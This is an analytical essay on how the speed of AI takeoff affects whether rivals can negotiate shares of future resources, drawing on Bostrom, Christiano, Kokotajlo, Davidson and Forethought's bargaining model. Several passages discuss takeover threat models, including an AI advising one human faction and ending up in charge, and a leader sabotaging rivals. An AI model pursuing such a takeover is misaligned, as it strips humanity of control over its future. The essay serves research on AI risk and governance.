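# Whether an abrupt or gradual AI transition leaves one chance or many to divide the future among rival values

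## What would be divided, and when would the chance to divide it be gone?

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence call its transition from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff." Some expect takeoff to last days or months, others many years. Much of the interest in its speed concerns safety, because a slow takeoff would give developers time to find and fix faults in their systems. The speed may also affect how resources are divided among people with different values. Advanced AI may determine who controls most of the resources that anyone will ever use, and those who do not gain that control might have one short period in which to obtain a share, or many chances over decades or longer.

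Suppose the United States and China are both close to building AI that can do any task a person can do. Each puts its own chance of winning at about one half and expects the winner to take nearly everything. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this pair to argue that both powers would do better to agree on a split than to gamble, provided they agree while neither knows who will win. Suppose there is also a religious community of a few hundred thousand people, with no chips, no army and a settled idea of how its descendants ought to live. It cannot win, but it might still get a share if sympathisers write a guarantee into a treaty between the two powers, or if the eventual winner grants one later. The chance to get a guarantee by treaty probably ends once the winner is known,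 but it is much harder to say how long the winner could still grant one.

A value system is a set of views about what is good, plus the people or AI systems who act on it. The community and its outlook make up a minority value system, because the community's members are too few or too weak to win control by themselves. In this case, the same is true of the citizens of nearly every country outside the race.

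### The stock of resources

"The future" here means all the energy, matter, computing power and territory in space that anyone could eventually use. A value system's resource share is the part of this stock that it directs. Almost all of the stock lies off Earth. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches this planet, so a civilisation that captured all of it could in principle raise its output a billionfold, if raw materials did not run short first. The stock also includes other stars. Will MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. The engineering is speculative,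 but if the estimate is even roughly right, resources that nobody owns today could be claimed fairly quickly once the technology exists.

The value of a small share depends on who gets it. Some values are satiable, meaning that beyond a certain amount, further resources add little. The religious community's values are satiable if it mainly wants a safe place to live by its own rules. A millionth of the sun's output is more than a thousand times all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and would meet such wishes many times over. Other values are linear, meaning that each further unit adds as much as the one before. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible would see getting only a millionth as losing nearly everything. The two great powers in the opening case fall somewhere between. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase matters equally to them, so going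 from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give reasons to think that people with satiable values, not just those with linear values, might want to fix the far future in place. AI could make societies so rich that people with satiable values would hardly feel the cost of buying stability. People with linear values who do not discount the future would want stability too, because they care most about how the bulk of space is used.

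Counting shares also misses the benefit a value system can get from resources that it does not direct, as when a majority pays for things that the minority also values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* contrasts idiosyncratic spending, such as on simulations of oneself, with spending on "consensium", an imaginary good that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. A small community may need fewer resources of its own if its neighbours are generous and share some of its tastes.

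If everyone eventually wanted the same things, there would be no rival values to divide the future among. *Convergence and Compromise* grants that people of very different outlooks already agree on health, wealth and autonomy, and that many apparently moral disputes are really about facts, but it still predicts only very limited convergence. That seems right to me, at least logically. Health and wealth serve almost any purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence of what people would do with a galaxy.

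### How fast is abrupt?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI transitions by how long they take. Fast ones take minutes to days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate transition was likely, because the effort going into improving AI would rise while the difficulty of improving it fell. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, this argument is one of the most controversial in the book.

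*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), gives the other measure. It calls a transition slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years, so even a slow transition would mean growth about eight times faster than people are used to. Christiano expected a slow transition because he thought someone would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful system before anyone built the system itself, and that version would transform the economy too.

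Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, applied Christiano's test to historical estimates of gross world product. He found only two periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. One ran from 4,000 to 3,000 BC. The other, which is less certain, ran from 10,000 to 4,000 BC and coincides with the beginning of agriculture. An abrupt transition by this test would therefore break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years. But the early records are sparse, and the pattern alone doesn't explain why AI should follow it.

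A five-year transition is moderate by Bostrom's definition and may be slow by Christiano's. Steady technical progress can also fail to show up in total output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may grow faster than everything else for years and still be too small a part of the economy to make a visible difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI produces a thousandth of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output then rises by about 3, 5, 12 and 44 percent in the first four years and by 145 percent in the fifth. Output more than doubles in one year without first doubling over four, so the transition fails Christiano's test for slowness, although AI grew at the same rate throughout.

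Davidson later measured ability instead of output. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimated how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to doing 100 percent. Assuming that this happens by 2100, he gave about a 25 percent chance that it would take under a year and a 50 percent chance that it would take under three. For going from 20 to 100 percent of AI research, he gave about a 10 percent chance of under a year and a 30 percent chance of under three. These estimates are old, but they are useful now for showing how much the length of the transition depends on where the measurement starts.

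Calendar time is probably the better measure of a transition's speed when studying how resources are divided, because negotiating and forming coalitions takes people weeks or years, whatever the growth rate. By that measure, an abrupt transition takes days to months and a gradual one takes many years. Bostrom's moderate range overlaps both.

### One power or several

A fast transition does not by itself give anyone control. Control would come from what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. She also notes that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone this advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

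A world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The extreme unipolar case is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off threats to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue very different goals, so the number of powers at the top is a poor guide to how many value systems get a share of the future.

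### When a window closes

A value system without control has a window for as long as it has a real chance of securing a lasting share of the future. Identifying when that window closes requires a definition of lock-in, and the most useful one comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They define a feature of the long-run future as becoming locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. These are the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours.

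They considered philosopher Toby Ord's definition of lock-in, under which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change, but set it aside because it requires first specifying who has the ability to make the change. MacAskill objects to definitions of that kind because rulers may be able to change their society but never do it. The probabilistic definition covers such cases. However, Forethought admits that it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time.

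To apply the definition to the religious community, let $p_t$ be the observer's probability, at time $t$, that the community ends up with a lasting share of at least size $s$. The window closes when $p_t$ falls to a negligible level, or when it rises close to 1 because the community already has its share. An enforceable guarantee is therefore also a lock-in, though a welcome one.

The probability $p_t$ already includes any realistic prospect of a later reprieve, so if a ruler might well hand out shares in a century's time, the window has not closed. If the observer's estimates are consistent, the chance that the probability ever climbs back from $p$ to some higher level $q$ is at most $p/q$. For example, once the community's chance is one in a thousand, the probability that it will ever return to one in ten is at most one in a hundred.

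The negligible level and the size $s$ are both choices, and MacAskill accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker forms of influence. The choice of $s$ affects whether the window counts as closed. For example, a treaty that gives two powers 99.99 percent of all resources and leaves the rest open to claims closes the window for a minority with linear values that wanted half, but the window has barely begun to close for the religious community.

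### Four things that come apart

Discussions of the transition often conflate its speed, the size of the leader's lead, the number of powers at the end, and whether anyone can later change the outcome. The lead is the calendar time between the leader and the next actor.

A fast transition need not involve a large lead. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company's competitors are only three to nine months behind. Leading technological projects in Grace's historical examples were commonly ahead by a few months to a few years, so the importance of such a lead depends on what the leader could do with it.

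A large lead also doesn't guarantee a single winner. Davidson imagines that the United States is far ahead in AI and that its companies compete to sell their services abroad. American AI systems instruct workers in German factories, who build robots that then build the next generation there. Through this diffusion of technology, most physical production ends up outside the leading country. Davidson holds this view tentatively, and he also describes how one country could peacefully outgrow all the others if it managed to block diffusion.

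The outcome may stay open even if there is a single winner. A world dictator might later cede power, as MacAskill concedes, or reflect at length and change course. MacAskill still counts the dictator's rise as an event with lasting effects, because a dictator would quite likely want to entrench their power. An elected world government would leave more room to change the outcome later.

Several powers, however, can produce a result that nobody can undo. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them after the first settlement could keep them indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a related case in which independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. Although power would be spread widely in such a world, a community that missed the first allocation could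 still be shut out for good.

The simple thesis treats all four as one. On this view, the front-runner in an abrupt transition pulls away, one power remains and its decisions stand, so everyone else has one chance to secure a share. In a gradual transition, rivals catch up, several powers remain and the division stays open to revision, so there are many chances. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* supports the part about the number of powers, but only as a tendency. A fast transition might be more likely to end with one power, while a slow one gives others time to catch up. The step from several powers to many chances needs a separate argument. The thesis would be wrong if groups shut out by an abrupt transition could still gain lasting shares afterwards, or if the last real chance in a gradual transition could pass years before it was over.

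## How does a fast transition turn a small lead into control?

The view that an abrupt transition leaves one power in control comes largely from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As AI systems improve, they do more of the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence 6* explains that once they do much of it themselves, a stage Bostrom calls the crossover, each improvement speeds up the next. If two projects follow the same path a few months apart, the leader reaches the crossover first, and for a while it may gain more in a week than its rival gains in a month. Grace, summarising Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, notes that the rival might already have begun its own takeoff and still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The leader could then use its systems to keep the rival from ever finishing.

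### Counting the lead in doublings

If AI capability doubles every $D$ months and the rival reaches each level $L$ months after the leader, the leader has completed $L/D$ more doublings and is $2^{L/D}$ times as capable. With a four-month lead, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and about 400 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Every 4 months | Every month | Every 2 weeks |
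|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | about 4,000 | about 70 million |

Progress would probably run into some limit long before anyone completed 26 doublings in a year, so the last figure is not a forecast.

The formula has a constant doubling time, but Bostrom expects it to fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's capability takes eight weeks to double, then four, two, one and half a week, and that a rival follows the same path four weeks later. When the rival starts, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. Fifteen weeks after its own start, the leader is nearly five times as capable as the rival, and half a week later nearly nine times, though the rival is still four weeks behind.

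All of this assumes that the lead stays the same length while everything speeds up. That assumption is the hardest part of the argument to defend. But even if the lead does stay the same length, being 400 times as capable doesn't make anyone 400 times as powerful.

### From better AI to more power

A leader with 400 times its rival's research capacity may quickly have better designs for weapons and robots, but it still has to build them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how robots could automate physical labour and robot factories could multiply until the leading side produces millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible, that the leader's economy would dwarf the others within a decade at most, and that older militaries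 would be hopelessly behind within years. He admits that nobody knows how much friction would slow this down.

At those growth rates, a short lead gives little industrial advantage. An economy growing by 30 percent a year grows only about 9 percent in four months, so a rival that started the same expansion four months later would have nearly as many factories. Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds only if industry grows much faster or the rival remains without the technology for years.

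Nuclear weapons weaken the link between capability and control further. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both could retaliate with more damage than it would accept. The United States did not gain control even while it had a monopoly on the bomb, between its first test in July 1945 and the first Soviet test in August 1949. It had too few bombs, of too little power, to subdue a country that had just survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. Interceptors on Aschenbrenner's scale might eventually end deterrence, and a sufficiently advanced country might find ways to disable its rivals' missiles before launch, but a leader with a lead of a few months might not have time to do either.

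The balance between attack and defence can also favour the leader. Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men and a tiny fraction of the region's wealth, and within about three years he ruled it. Readers of Grace's guide debated whether this was a decisive advantage, since disease killed much of the population and many local enemies of the Aztecs joined the Spanish side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could gain allies in the same way. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. If so, the ratio of resources a leader needs is much smaller than a count of factories and soldiers would suggest, but disease contributed so much to the conquest of Mexico that it is hard to say how much smaller.

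### Christiano's reply

Christiano doubts that the ratio would get large enough for a small group. In a reply that Grace printed in her guide to the chapter, he points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through one side in a war. A small group with a technical advantage still does less research than everyone else combined unless the advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It will usually sell or lease its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. In wartime the fear of helping an enemy may outweigh that income, but then countries form coalitions and share technology within them until at most a handful of factions are left.

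Christiano also estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that the team need only beat the world's armies, and Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave it smaller than those armies. He thought a government was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start taking the world's resources by force.

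A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, so a team with a four-month lead would be that far ahead only if capability doubled about every nine days and turned into productivity one for one. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold advantage to match everyone else combined. Christiano accepts that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war handily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

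Christiano expects no sudden jump mainly because he thinks a slightly worse system will come before the powerful one. He argued in 2018 that the earlier system would give its owners almost as much military capability, so the leader would face rivals who could already fight back. This applies most clearly before the crossover. During that period, as Grace remarks, most of the improvement in the leader's AI comes from the rest of the world, which is presumably improving about as fast.

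AI progress that begins gradually can still become abrupt. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, an entry in a personal wiki on AI safety, describes a path on which AI advances gradually until it is somewhat below human level in general ability, then crosses a threshold and takes off abruptly. The entry quotes the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world already far along a slow one. On such a path, policymakers would have years of warning and rivals would have strong AI of their own, but the first system past the threshold could still be much better than anything the rivals had. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

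### Could a gradual transition produce the same result?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could take over the world if it wanted to.

Kokotajlo started from military history. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Planes fighting those of 30 years before would be limited only by their ammunition. He expressed the gap in chess ratings, guessing that Germany in 1939 would stand about 400 points above the whole world of 1910, which means winning about nine times in ten. A 30-year lead would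 therefore have been enough historically, if any country had ever had one. Kokotajlo divided the 30 years by the assumed speed-up of 10 to 100 and concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during the transition.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how a project could get that far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to use, even though its rivals together discover more. Having more ideas also speeds up discovery, so its lead in ideas grows. Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints past customs officers. But Kokotajlo thought that one AI project would leak much less than a national economy had, and that investors or a government could fund it for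 about five years while it sold little.

Kokotajlo also sketched how such a transition might go. Several companies become secretive early on, and spying, leaks and sales cut the leader's one-year lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at the speed-up he assumed, they equal 5 to 50 years. For six months to match his historical 30 years, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast, so the scenario depends on a speed-up near the upper end of Christiano's range.

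Critics also attacked the time-travel comparison. Germany in 1939 depended on imported fuel and steel, and it lacked the reserves to finish conquering Europe even in its own time. If Germany had been moved to 1910, its tanks would have outrun every army they met until the fuel ran out, and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied more. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before then, or rebuilt its economy within a year or two. The critics could also point to Afghanistan. In 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, and the United States had something close to a 30-year advantage but still suffered a political defeat.

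The objection about supplies seems stronger for AI than for Germany. A country that is 30 years ahead has factories 30 years ahead. An AI company with a similar lead would have advanced designs but depend on the same mines, power stations and chip factories as its rivals. Davidson makes this point about ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips. He thinks that even a company with far better AI would need many months to replace those machines, and that ASML could wait and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the company could buy ASML, outbid it for its suppliers or steal its data.

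### The step that Kokotajlo withdrew

A little over a year later, Kokotajlo reviewed his own post and concluded that the argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He believed his critics had missed this mistake.

Suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and lacks 300 that the leader has, which puts it three years behind. If public research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and is less than four months behind, even though the leader has kept all its secrets. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 3,000 ideas. Kokotajlo wrote that holding a three-year lead through a gradual transition is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century, at least when the leader produces only a small part of the general progress.

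He illustrated this with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart, as happens when every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If nine-tenths of the push instead comes from a wind that blows on both cars, representing public research, the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

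The correction also changes how to read the formula for the lead. Let $G$ be the number of ideas that the leader has and the rival lacks, $r$ the number of ideas that the rival gains per month, and $n$ the number that it takes to double capability. Then $L = G/r$ and $D = n/r$, so

$$2^{L/D} = 2^{G/n}.$$

The pace $r$ cancels out, so if $n$ stays roughly constant, faster progress puts the leader further ahead only by increasing $G$. This happens when the leader makes much of the new progress in secret or when its rivals don't copy that progress any faster than before.

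Kokotajlo withdrew only the claim that a front-runner has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a gradual transition, and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He also thought that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, since it would make much of the progress itself. Such a company might gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, without having to defeat the United States in a war.

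### Do leaks speed up too?

Because $G$ depends on copying, the argument depends on how quickly rivals copy a leader's discoveries. Suppose that rivals take a year to copy a discovery today, and that progress becomes 100 times as fast. If copying speeds up by the same factor, it takes less than four days and $G$ is unchanged. If copying still takes a year, rivals are always behind by what would be a century of progress at today's pace. The lead then stays at one year however fast progress becomes, and Bostrom's arithmetic applies in full.

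In 2019 Kokotajlo assumed that leaks and successful spying would hardly speed up, because people would not change and would still work in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo defended a stronger version of this claim. He argued that if one country makes progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers will still need the usual time to reverse-engineer its latest product, which will be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder because AI systems would do all the sensitive work. No human employee would know anything worth stealing, and there would be no job in which to place a spy.

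Davidson did not see why copying should speed up less than inventing. A copier does the same kind of work as an inventor and starts with clues, such as a physical product or a published description. He also thought that spying and hacking account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling and publishing matter more. The two then noticed that Davidson had pictured the rivals as European firms using powerful AI to copy American technology, while Kokotajlo had pictured them as human engineers facing superintelligence.

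To gauge how good the rivals' AI would be, Kokotajlo cited the scenario *AI 2027*, which he had worked on. In it, when the leader's AI speeds up its research on algorithms a hundredfold, a project six months behind still has AI short of the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that the same gap was about a millionfold in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He thought this might be equivalent to the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He conceded that under such conditions German firms using Chinese AI probably could not copy American products quickly enough.

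Davidson did not accept that the gap would last. AI cannot keep improving forever through better software alone, and when that progress levels off, the rivals should soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories then takes many more years, they have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the improvement in AI, so that the leader would by then already have more than half the world's productive capacity. He also expected a leader to use its months of superiority to sabotage its rivals. Davidson called sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument, but was less sure that a company would attempt it.

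The exchange suggests that how quickly rivals can copy a leader depends partly on the speed of the transition. In a gradual transition, a rival six months behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's and can use it to copy. In an abrupt one, the leader may have superhuman systems while that rival's are no better than a good engineer. A fast transition can therefore make the same lead in time produce a larger gap in capability, and make that gap harder to close.

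Leaders can slow diffusion by keeping their technology secret. But in the debate over Kokotajlo's original post, Christiano argued that a project that refuses to sell its technology gives up the income it needs to develop more, and that in a rapidly growing economy its backers would soon look poor beside its competitors' customers. A project can partly avoid this by selling services without revealing how they work, as search engines do. A government could also tax the whole AI industry and spend the money on one secret project, whose funding would then grow along with everyone else's. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom thought that openness about source code and science could tighten the competition around the time of the transition.

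### Which combinations give one actor control?

A leader needs a large enough advantage and must stay ahead until it has turned that advantage into power. The advantage it needs depends on its size. A country with a quarter of the world's economy might need only a few-fold advantage, while a small company might need a thousands-fold advantage unless it can use a government's power.

The most dangerous combination is an abrupt transition, a lead of months and little diffusion. If capabilities double every two weeks, a four-month lead puts a major power about 400 times ahead, so it could lose most of that advantage while turning research into weapons and still have more than it needs. But it would have to act quickly, because if its progress levels off, a rival four months behind catches up four months later, unless the leader has by then disabled the rival or locked in a larger industrial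 base. Nuclear deterrence could outlast such a brief lead.

With the same two-week doublings but a lead of only two weeks, the leader is just twice as capable as its rivals, and several actors would probably come through the transition together. A fast transition therefore isn't enough to give the leader control, and neither is a long lead if rivals can quickly buy, copy or steal most of what the leader knows. In that case, the lead in months shrinks as progress accelerates, and the leader may never be far ahead.

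A gradual transition usually leaves the ratio between the leader and its rivals small. With yearly doublings and a four-month lead, the leader is ahead by about a quarter. The advantage can still become decisive if a project backed by a large state does much of the research itself and keeps it secret for years. For instance, a one-year lead with four-month doublings puts the leader ahead by a factor of eight, which might be enough for the United States or China but would be far too little for a company acting alone. A leader can also win without such secrets if its economy keeps growing faster than the others, which the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage.

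## Why do the gains from agreeing on shares shrink as a winner emerges?

Two neighbours can agree to split the cost if either of their houses burns down, and both gain because neither knows whose house it will be. After a fire, the neighbour whose house is still standing has no selfish reason to agree. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. Nobody is sure who will build it or where, and most people value extra wealth less the more they have, so a scheme to redistribute some of the winnings would benefit nearly everyone if they adopted it in advance. People probably also value extra power less the more they have. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

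*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea to the United States and China. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has that reason to share. Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements, which is the source of the opening example of two evenly matched powers, quantifies how the gains disappear.

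### The model

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Unless they make a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both sides agree that the United States would win with probability $p$. Each side's utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is for it, is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0.

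Without a deal, the United States has an expected utility of $4p$ and China has $4(1-p)$. The certainty equivalent converts these figures back into resources. It is the guaranteed amount that an actor finds exactly as good as a given gamble. A guaranteed amount $c$ is worth $\log_{10} c$, so the United States is indifferent when $\log_{10} c = 4p$. This gives

$$\text{CE}_{US} = 10^{4p}, \qquad \text{CE}_{China} = 10^{4(1-p)}.$$

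At even odds, both are $10^2 = 100$ units. Each power would accept anything over 1 percent of the total in place of an even chance at everything, because with logarithmic utility a fall from 100 units to 1 is as bad as a rise from 100 to 10,000 is good. The surplus from a deal is what is left to divide after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}.$$

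| US chance of winning | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus, share of total | US : China if they halve the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98% | 50 : 50 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 84% | 58 : 42 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% | 70 : 30 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% | 82 : 18 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% | 96 : 4 |

The United States accepts an even split as long as $4p$ is no more than $\log_{10} 5{,}000$, or about 3.7. Both sides therefore accept an even split only when $p$ is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, both still prefer some division to the race, but the terms become very lopsided.

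### Why waiting costs both sides

The odds can also move back towards even, so a power that is behind might hope to get better terms by waiting. Forethought's answer has two parts.

The first is that neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. If both are rational and have the same information, $p$ already reflects any movement they could foresee. Their best estimate of tomorrow's probability is therefore today's, $\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t$. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

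The second is that the surplus is a concave function of $p$, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere:

$$S''(p) = -16 \ln^2(10)\,\bigl(10^{4p} + 10^{4(1-p)}\bigr) < 0.$$

On such a curve, a step away from even odds loses more surplus than an equal step towards them gains. The steps average to zero, so the expected surplus cannot rise, $\mathbb{E}[S(p_{t+1}) \mid p_t] \le S(p_t)$.

Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to raise it to 95 percent or lower it to 65 percent. The surplus is now 84 percent of the total. It will fall to 37 percent if the chance rises and grow to 96 percent if the chance falls, so the expected surplus next year is 66 percent.

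The side that is ahead may still prefer to hold out. If the two powers always halve the surplus, the United States gets 5,789 units by dealing now. By waiting it gets either 8,154 or 5,187, a gamble it values the same as a guaranteed 6,503. China gets 4,211 by dealing now and values waiting at only 2,981. To get a deal now, China would therefore have to offer better terms. If it offers the average of the two later divisions, 6,670 units for the United States and 3,330 for itself, both sides do better than by waiting. Forethought reaches the same conclusion from the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will not pass up a joint gain.

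However, the drop from 84 to 66 percent overstates the loss from the year's delay, because the surplus measures the gain over never making a deal. Two powers that deal a year late still divide all 10,000 units, and in this example they lose only the insurance against one year's news, worth about 5 percent of the total. The loss becomes very large if they wait until one of them has won.

Hirshleifer (1971) gave the general result in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. He imagined people who own claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two possible futures. If, before they trade, someone announces which future will occur, those who hold the wrong claims find them worthless and can no longer insure. Risk-averse people would therefore pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Once they had traded, the same announcement would do them no harm. By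 this logic, the two powers should agree on shares before finding out who would have won.

Hirshleifer showed that an early announcement has real value if producers can switch to the goods that will be needed. In the model in *The Two Faces of Information*, where people can also protect themselves against shocks, public information helps them prepare but makes it harder for them to insure one another. An early deal between great powers could forgo some of the benefits of preparation, since the powers would sign before they knew, for instance, which resources in space were worth having.

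### What the model implies about speed

Forethought's model doesn't include time, so any conclusion about fast and slow transitions is an inference from it. When $p$ reaches 1, the United States will accept nothing less than the whole total and the surplus is gone, whether $p$ took five weeks or fifty years to get there. The speed of the transition determines how long the surplus lasts.

Suppose the odds on the eventual winner start at 1 to 1 and double at regular intervals as evidence of its lead builds up. The surplus is 95 percent of the total after one doubling, 84 percent after two, 64 percent after three and 42 percent after four. It drops below half after about 3.6 doublings, when the odds are roughly 12 to 1. That takes about seven weeks if the odds double every two weeks, and more than three and a half years if they double every year.

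Most of the surplus therefore remains until the odds are very lopsided, which helps powers that start negotiating late. But seven weeks is very little time for a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues note that countries typically need years or decades to develop and carry out well-considered norms, policies and institutions, and they expect rapid change to strain existing agreements.

The powers may have longer than those seven weeks to agree even if the transition is abrupt, because the surplus shrinks as they learn who will win. If nobody can tell who will be ahead when the transition begins, the odds may stay near even for years beforehand, and the powers could sign at any time. They would have to take the prospect seriously while it still looked remote, which is perhaps the harder requirement. In a gradual transition, the news can also arrive early. If everyone can see that one country's lead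 will compound, the odds may reach 99 to 1 long before that country has a decisive advantage.

Rivals could also keep their odds of winning from changing. In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of Forethought's paper, one reader argued that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to do it safely. The reader's concern was safety, but such an agreement would also preserve the gains from agreeing on shares for as long as it stopped either side from pulling ahead.

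If no one can win decisively, the model's deadline disappears. The two powers would still face uncertain fortunes, and two risk-averse parties can gain from sharing risk whenever their fortunes don't rise and fall exactly together. In Forethought's simplest example, one of two agents will end up with 100 units of resources and the other with 25, with equal chances either way. If their utility is the square root of their resources, the gamble is worth about 56 guaranteed units to each, while pooling guarantees each 62.5. That gain is much smaller than in the race for everything. But without a final winner, new uncertainty would keep creating chances to insure.

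### How much depends on the logarithm?

Logarithmic utility makes both powers extremely afraid of losing, and square-root utility makes them less so. With square-root utility, the certainty equivalents become $(1+99p)^2$ and $(1+99(1-p))^2$, and the surplus at even odds falls to 49 percent. With linear utility, the surplus is practically zero.

| US chance of winning | Surplus, logarithmic | Surplus, square root | Surplus, linear |
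|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 37% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 2% | 0% |

With square-root utility, both sides prefer an even split only if $p$ is between about 0.30 and 0.70, so a side with an 80 percent chance of winning would turn it down.

Two powers with values linear in resources have no reason to insure each other, since each values a half chance of everything as much as a certain half. They can gain from agreeing only what a conflict would have destroyed. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, the gain is that fifth, and it does not shrink as one side becomes the clearer favourite. But it vanishes once one side can win without much of a fight.

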